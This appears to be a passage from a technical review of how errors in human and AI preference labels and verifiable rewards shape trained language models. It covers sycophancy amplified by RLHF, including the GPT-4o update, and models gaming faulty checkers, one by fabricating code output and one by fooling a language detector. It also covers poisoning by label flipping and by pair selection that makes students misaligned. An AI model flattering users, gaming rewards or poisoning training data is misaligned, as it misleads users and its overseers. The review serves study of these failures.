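A few hundred one-sided pairs can create such a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all examples of the format under study. They then added pairs in which the chosen response contained a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. They tested the reward model on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format. Without the added pairs, the model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, 500 pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

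These few pairs had a large effect partly because no other labels contradicted them. Format was also the only difference between the two responses, so nothing else could explain the preference. Ordinary data contains other evidence that competes with a bias, but models can still learn it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs designed to test for such shortcuts. Deliberately chosen label flips generally do more harm than random ones at the same rate. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that careful selection reduces the number of flips needed for a given effect.

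Reinforcement learning can then amplify the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For the ideal policy under a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β, their result can be written as:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting responses)

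Suppose the SFT model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores agreement 0.94 higher than correction, the same size as the length bias calculated above. With β at 0.5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 6.5, and the policy agrees in 62% of its responses. If the SFT model never agreed with false claims, the bias would have no effect.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when biased labels produce this reward gap, assuming unlimited data. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they take the log-odds that annotators choose agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. This average can be negative even when annotators lean towards agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose agreement 55% of the time in nine tenths of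 the pairs but only 5% of the time in the rest, the average is about −0.11, and the reward model favours correction on average.

To see how common the gap is, they tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, and the agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Because they measured reward models and not labels, some of the gap may come from the models scoring correctness poorly. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in it.

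### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Users who rate a chatbot's replies are labelling responses to their own prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in a way that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

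The case illustrates how a bias shared by many users can persist even in a large amount of feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so careless clicks should have largely averaged out, but a common preference for agreeable answers would not have. The case also suggests that the harm depends on how much weight training gives to skewed feedback, since OpenAI describes thumbs-down ratings as often useful.

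The case is limited evidence about label error, though. A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user liked a reply, and it becomes a wrong label only when training treats it as a judgement that the reply was good. OpenAI did not publish an error rate for the ratings or a comparison with a model trained without them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI said in an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed. The skewed signal is therefore one likely cause, but OpenAI's account does not show how large its effect was.

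The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small group of users relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which could share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user results and released the update.

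## Training on labels produced by another model

When one model labels a whole dataset, all the labels reflect that model's tendencies. If its sampling randomness is switched off, it gives the same pair of responses the same label every time, so its errors are never random in the strict sense. How much these errors harm a model trained on the labels depends largely on whether that model can learn to predict the errors.

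### How AI feedback is made

A developer typically collects prompts, has a model write two or more responses to each, and asks a judge model to choose between the responses or score each one. The judge's instruction may be a plain question about which response is better, a written principle (for example, to prefer the response that better protects people's privacy), or a rubric, which is a list of criteria to score one at a time. The judge's choices become preference pairs for DPO or for training a reward model, and its scores can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

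*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn a judge's answers into a label. For the address pair, the judge would read both responses twice, in opposite orders, and answer each time with a single letter. Suppose the judge gives the refusal's letter a probability of 0.9 when the refusal comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. The average is 0.8, so the refusal becomes the chosen response.

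Anthropic's constitutional AI made this approach well known in 2022. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to written principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of replies using such principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the method still used an initial phase of RLHF. In 2023, Google researchers reported that people liked summaries from a policy trained on AI labels about as much as summaries from one trained on human labels. But two policies of similar average quality can make different mistakes, and the mistakes of a policy trained on AI labels depend on the model that produced the labels.

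### Biases of AI judges

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, as one of the most extensively studied biases. It is also one of the easiest to control. If the developer randomises the order of the responses, position is unrelated to content, and the resulting errors behave like random label flips. Judging each pair in both orders removes much of the bias. Position bias does lasting harm mainly when order is correlated with content, for example if one model's responses always come first.

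Randomising the order of responses doesn't help with length bias, because a long response is long in either position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges and reward models both favour longer responses, and that fake references and rich formatting sway AI judges as well as people. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer responses, but the fourth, Skywork, did not. The paper warns that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can hide such differences. Choosing this way may even favour a biased judge, because if the human labels also favour length, a judge with the same bias will match more of them.

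Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, is harder to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model may rate its own text higher because the text really is better. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with this by using questions with known answers. They also asked whether judges favour other models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance is:

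similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The full version also accounts for the probabilities the models give each option.

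Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers to 8,707 hard exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this was because more accurate models were also more similar to good judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

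A judge without an answer key probably accepts the answers it would have given, and so misses mistakes it shares with the model it is judging. Using a different model as judge doesn't remove the problem if both models have learned the same errors. In preference data, such a judge would tend to mark responses from related models as chosen. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models readily learn to favour the style of particular models, so a student trained on these labels could learn the same preference.

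Evaluation can also miss the damage from wrong labels when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines the problem as the judge giving the student inflated scores because of this relationship. The student's win rate could then rise without the student getting any better.

### When a student outperforms its teacher

*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that policies trained on AI judges' rubric scores inherit the judges' biases. Inheritance is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers, where experimenters can count how many of the labeling model's mistakes are repeated by the model trained on its labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family to study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

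They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where the student ends up between its supervisor and this ceiling:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

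If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Nearly all the students scored above zero, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalisation. They argue that this happens because the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and it mainly learns from the labels which task to perform.

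| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next |
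| Reward modelling on ChatGPT comparisons | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the text without labels |

The confidence loss made the largest difference. It raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student.

Reward modelling, the task closest to preference training, gave the worst result. The labels treated as correct were OpenAI's own preference data, which presumably contain errors. Random errors in the test labels can't explain the low PGR, because they pull all three accuracies towards 50% by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. Systematic errors could explain part of it, since a student that rejected a mistake common to the human labels would be marked wrong. Another possibility is that pretraining gives a model a less clear idea of what annotators prefer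 than of, say, whether one sentence contradicts another.

The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors on new examples more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they repeated some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not seen any example twice by then, so it was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point required correct labels.

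Larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold when people are the supervisors. Pretraining text is full of human behaviour, so human errors may be much easier for a strong model to imitate than a small language model's errors.

### Errors that a student can and cannot imitate

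Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters how predictable a supervisor's mistakes are, by building supervisors whose mistakes were either fully predictable or completely unpredictable. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. In the predictable case, the supervisor could use only some of the features while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's decisions. The student did hardly any better than its supervisor.

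They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. It had averaged out the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

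In fine-tuning experiments, performance gap recovered (PGR) also varied widely with the kind of error, even at the same error rate. When the experimenters put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a weak model's natural mistakes. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's label to the end of each prompt so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to 4.6% when the student was trained with the confidence loss.

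Using a strong student therefore does little to protect against an AI judge's best-known biases, such as those involving length and formatting. These features are among the easiest for a model to detect, so errors that depend on them are easy to imitate. Weak-to-strong generalisation may help more with mistakes that come from the judge's limited ability, such as misjudging a difficult argument, because these don't follow a simple rule.

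### Similar teachers and students

Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models, using four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the same language tasks. Students gained most on tasks where their predictions were least similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the raw correlation reflects how much the student had left to learn.

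Before training, the students averaged 75.1% accuracy, and the supervisors, already fine-tuned for each task, averaged 4.1 points more. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' average by 7.4 points, while training on correct labels raised it by 11.2. The PGR was therefore about 46%.

On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on correct labels, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated at most 28.1% of those mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked. Some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model also differ on borderline questions.

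These results favour a judge whose mistakes differ from the student's, but such judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit the value of a panel of judges. *Judging the Judges* reports that combining judges reduces each judge's own biases but not those they share. It adds that discarding responses on which judges disagree may remove cases where a single judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

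### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out mathematically why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. They assume squared-error loss and a student that trains only a linear layer on fixed features. A supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the simplest case:

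student's error = A + representable part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. Suppose A is 1. Supervisor X has a total error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1, so its student ends up with an error of 2. Supervisor Y has a total error of only 3, but the student can represent all of it, so its student ends up with an error of 4. Y gives more accurate labels and produces the worse student.

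The split depends on the correct answers, so a developer can't calculate it from unlabelled data. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student that is better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. The best combination of the two supervisors gives the first a weight of 3/8 in one world and 5/8 in the other.

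Some clean labels resolve the question, and a modest number may be enough. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, regardless of how many features the student has. A developer comparing five AI judges could therefore train a student on each judge's labels and compare the students, rather than the judges, on a small, carefully labelled set.

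Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. Among the supervisors they constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. They leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice. The theory also doesn't account for how a language model's features change when the whole model is fine-tuned, although its main conclusion matches what Burns and colleagues observed.

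### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits unrelated to the task. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call this effect subliminal learning.

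Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, around ten times the rate of the control models. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, the student's rate was about 8%.

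The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights. Animal preferences mostly failed to transfer between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues explain why with a proof for a simple case. If a teacher takes one small training step from a starting point it shares with the student, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any data also tends to move it closer to the teacher in other respects.

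Later work confirms the effect but finds it inconsistent. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. Students' preference for the teacher's animal rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 2.1 for wolves, while the change for owls was not statistically significant. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a trait that is similar, but not identical, to the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that teachers with equally strong preferences can pass them on to very different degrees. Testing a teacher for a trait, or a student for exactly the same trait, can therefore miss a transfer.

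In all these studies, the teacher wrote the text. A judge supplies far less information, as little as one bit per pair, but Magistrali and colleagues found that this can be enough to pass on a preference. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, a copy of the same model, was told to love a particular animal. The researchers marked as chosen the sequence whose probability this instruction raised most, and as rejected the one whose probability it raised least. They trained one student on these labels with DPO and another on the reversed labels, and compared them on 50 versions of a question about favourite animals. They also tried the more usual kind of judge, which reads two sequences and picks one.

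| Questions on which the normal labels produced the stronger preference | Cat | Lion | Panda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels from the judge's internal probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Judge names its choice, with the bias from an instruction | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Judge names its choice, with the bias from fine-tuning and an instruction | 2% | 84% | 62% |

If the labels carried no trait, these figures should average about 50%. Labels based on the judge's internal probabilities clearly transmitted a preference for cats and lions. When the judge names its choice instead, several results are the opposite of what transmission would produce. For cats, both students in the second row usually favoured the animal more than a control model did, so something other than the direction of the labels must have affected them. The questions are also similar to one another, so a chance difference between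 two trained models could affect the results on nearly all of them. The evidence that ordinary judgements pass on hidden traits is therefore weak.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning. The student models wrote invented words or numbers, eight attempts per prompt, and training favoured the attempts to which the judge assigned the highest probability. Each student had an otherwise identical counterpart whose judge preferred a different animal. In 18 of 48 combinations of model, text type and animals, the student shifted towards its judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small. The largest changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18%, and the animals that students actually named hardly changed.

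When Kim and Choi trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared in the two combinations they tested. It also disappeared with judges built on other models, even larger ones from the student's own family. They repeated the main experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, 6 of 12 combinations showed a transfer, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's trait. Rudeness and harshness shifted the students' implied choices by at most one percentage point. These students had fewer than 2 billion parameters. A judge that follows a rubric might also behave differently from one that only scores a text by the probability it assigns to it.

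Selection is a more powerful route than labelling. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, take an ordinary preference dataset and change none of its labels. They score each response by how much an instruction s raises its probability:

score = log P(response | s, prompt) − log P(response | prompt)

They then keep the pairs in which the chosen response outscores the rejected one by the most. When the instruction was to answer in Spanish, a student trained on the selected pairs did so, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Each pair pushes the student only slightly, but the pushes all go in the same direction. If 25,000 pairs each push by 0.05 units on average, they total 1,250 units, whereas 25,000 one-unit pushes in random directions would typically total about 158.

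These effects carry over between model families, unlike those of number lists, perhaps because the pairs contain ordinary language that different models represent in similar ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000, and training on them made students more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random subset. A model that filters a dataset can therefore change what students learn even if every remaining label is correct. These experiments deliberately selected pairs for a trait, so they show what a malicious filter could do but are weaker evidence about a filter that merely has a quirk.

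### When AI labels are the better choice

Human labels also contain errors, some of them correlated, so correlated errors don't rule out AI labels. The choice between human and AI labels depends on how many errors each source makes, where they fall and how much data the developer can afford. Suppose people mislabel 25% of pairs at random. An AI judge mislabels only 10%, but all of its errors fall in a recognisable group that makes up 15% of the pairs. Two thirds of the AI labels in that group are wrong, so a student model trained on the AI labels learns the wrong preference there and stays at about 85% accuracy however many labels the developer adds.

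The AI labels are all correct on the other 85% of pairs, and matching them on close calls would take about four times as many human labels. AI labels are therefore better for a small dataset, but human labels become better once the dataset is large enough. If the developer can identify the difficult group, it is best to use human labels for that group and AI labels for the rest.

AI labels are most attractive for questions with checkable answers, on which the human-guided AI annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* did better than people without AI help. Even a judge model weaker than the student model can be useful if the student has already learned the task and the judge's mistakes follow no simple rule. AI labels are less attractive for judging style, for comparing short refusals with long, compliant answers, and for comparing answers from models related to the judge with answers from other models.

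Using a judge from a different model family makes hidden traits less likely to transfer, but the judge may still favor longer responses, as model judges usually do. Developers therefore need human labels for each group of pairs where they suspect a bias. Two hundred careful labels per group would measure the judge's error rate to within about seven percentage points, which is usually enough to tell whether most of its labels in that group are wrong.

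## Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

A reward model that is wrong about few responses can still mislead reinforcement learning, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The more strongly training optimizes for high scores, the more it selects for overrated responses.

### How selection favours overrated responses

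The effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-n selection, in which a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a perfect scorer would gain 1.77. The noisy scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score is on average 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 above the mean. Half of the variance in the scores comes from error, so on average half of that 2.50 is also error, and the true gain is only 1.25.

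With 1,000 responses, the highest score is 4.58 above the mean, while the true gain in quality is 2.29. Both the overestimate and the true quality of the selected response grow with the number of responses, so errors of this kind make selection less efficient but not harmful.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature that adds 10 points to its score, while its true quality is 2 points below average. With batches of 16, 1.6% contain such a response, and the average true gain falls from 1.25 to about 1.20. With batches of 1,000, 63% contain one, and the average true gain is about −0.4, which is worse than choosing at random. A developer who checked 200 random responses would probably not see one. Shortcuts that reward models learn from their training data can produce errors like this.

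In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation with a gold reward model. The gold reward rose at first with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, then stalled or fell. They found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects this. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule from their bound, which is that the divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times as much data can allow about 4.6 more units of divergence. For comparison, best-of-16 selection uses about 1.8 units. Aouad and colleagues tested the bound by selecting and reweighting fixed sets of responses, not by training a policy.

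### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

A policy also needs scores that differ enough to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among responses that the policy is likely to write. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

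They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using a gold reward model to label the preference pairs. The reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback, which contains other models' responses. They also compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order and put all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
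| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

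On UltraFeedback, the policy's true improvement after one epoch correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy at −0.51. The negative correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately made slow, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

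Random label errors can slow reinforcement learning even when the reward model still ranks responses correctly, because they shrink large differences between reward scores more than small ones. Rescaling the scores doesn't undo this.

### Wrong answers in an answer key

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs tests on the code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Errors in the reward come from wrong entries in the key and from the checker, which may, for example, reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

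A common algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write a group of responses to each problem and gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. It then computes:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every response in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

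Random errors weaken this signal much as they weaken preference labels. If the checker accepts a share a of incorrect responses and rejects a share b of correct ones, the average reward for correct responses exceeds that for incorrect ones by 1 − a − b. When both shares equal ε, the difference is the familiar factor 1 − 2ε. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

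A wrong entry in the answer key differs from a random flip of the reward because its effect depends on whether the policy produces that wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the policy can't produce it. Every response to that problem then gets a reward of zero, so the problem is wasted but the policy learns nothing false. A wrong label is active if the policy sometimes produces it, and training then reinforces the mistake.

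Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. They created inactive noise by replacing correct answers with strings the model was unlikely to write, and active noise by replacing them with wrong answers the model had just produced. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with and without their relabelling method. The model scored 24.8 before this training.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, relabelled | Active | Active, relabelled |
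| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% inactive noise, the model still improved by 11 points from only 80 correctly labelled problems, but with 90% active noise it ended up worse than before training. The table has no score for clean labels, so it doesn't show how much the first 10% of errors lowered the score.

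### The early phase and relabelling

Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on mislabelled problems at about the same rate as on correctly labelled ones. Later, the mislabelled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that all problems share the same weights, so learning to solve one correctly labelled problem also helps with others. In their simplified analysis, the correct answer to a mislabelled problem gains on the wrong label at a rate of:

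γ(1 − ε)G_c − εG_n

Here γ measures how much learning carries over between problems, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, training favours the correct answer as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The analysis assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong label.

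Online Label Refinement uses this early phase to correct wrong labels. After about five epochs, it replaces a label with the model's most common answer if the share of responses giving the most common answer has been rising over the epochs and the current answer was also the most common one in the past. With 50% active noise, accuracy on the training problems had stalled at about 60%, and relabelling raised it to over 80%. More than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct, and dropping either condition lowered that figure by about 20 points.

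Across the five noise rates, relabelling raised the benchmark average by 3.6 points for inactive noise and 3.9 for active noise. The gains vary irregularly between rates, so chance probably affects the individual figures. With 4,000 problems and 50% noise, the gains were 5.6 points for inactive noise and 3.6 for active noise.

Keeping only the examples with the smallest loss, a standard remedy from image classification, cut the score under 50% active noise from 35.5 to 18.1. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all responses received the same reward, not that the label is right. Ignoring the answer key and rewarding the most common answer throughout gave 36.9, slightly better than using a key that was half wrong. That approach is risky over longer runs. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward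 kept rising.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found a smaller loss from a few wrong labels. The loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%, when the wrong labels were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written before training. Yang and colleagues' active noise is closer to a worst case because they kept generating new wrong answers to match what the model currently wrote, whereas a fixed wrong answer can become inactive as the model improves.

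Naturally occurring errors can do at least as much harm. The same paper corrected 600 examples of translating questions into database queries, 62% of which had contained errors. Training on the corrected versions raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points in five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the errors harmed even the largest model. Correcting for known noise rates gave no consistent improvement.

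### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

If a checker accepts wrong answers that have some feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add decimal numbers, using deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and still did most of the arithmetic. Its accuracy ended at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

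Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the trigger appears before training and whether responses that contain it are better or worse than average. A common trigger causes collapse if it accompanies bad answers. If it accompanies good answers, progress stops early because every response soon gets full reward. A rare trigger that accompanies bad answers tends to disappear.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. Learning stalled when the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. A checker that accepted such answers on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at first but led to a worse result, probably because its errors all pushed the policy in one direction.

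Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector.

### Improvement from random rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise some models' benchmark scores even when the rewards are wrong or random. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched wrong labels raised it by 24.1, and assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4. The wrong and random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

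A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about correctness, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to reasoning in Python code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those accuracies had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, so the increased use of code explains at most about half of the gain.

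They attribute the rise to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 but fall only to 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to make already likely behaviour more likely.

*Noisy Data is Destructive* challenges the result for wrong answers but doesn't address the coin-toss result. At least 16% of the labels in the wrong-answer dataset were actually correct, and after the researchers removed them, training did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

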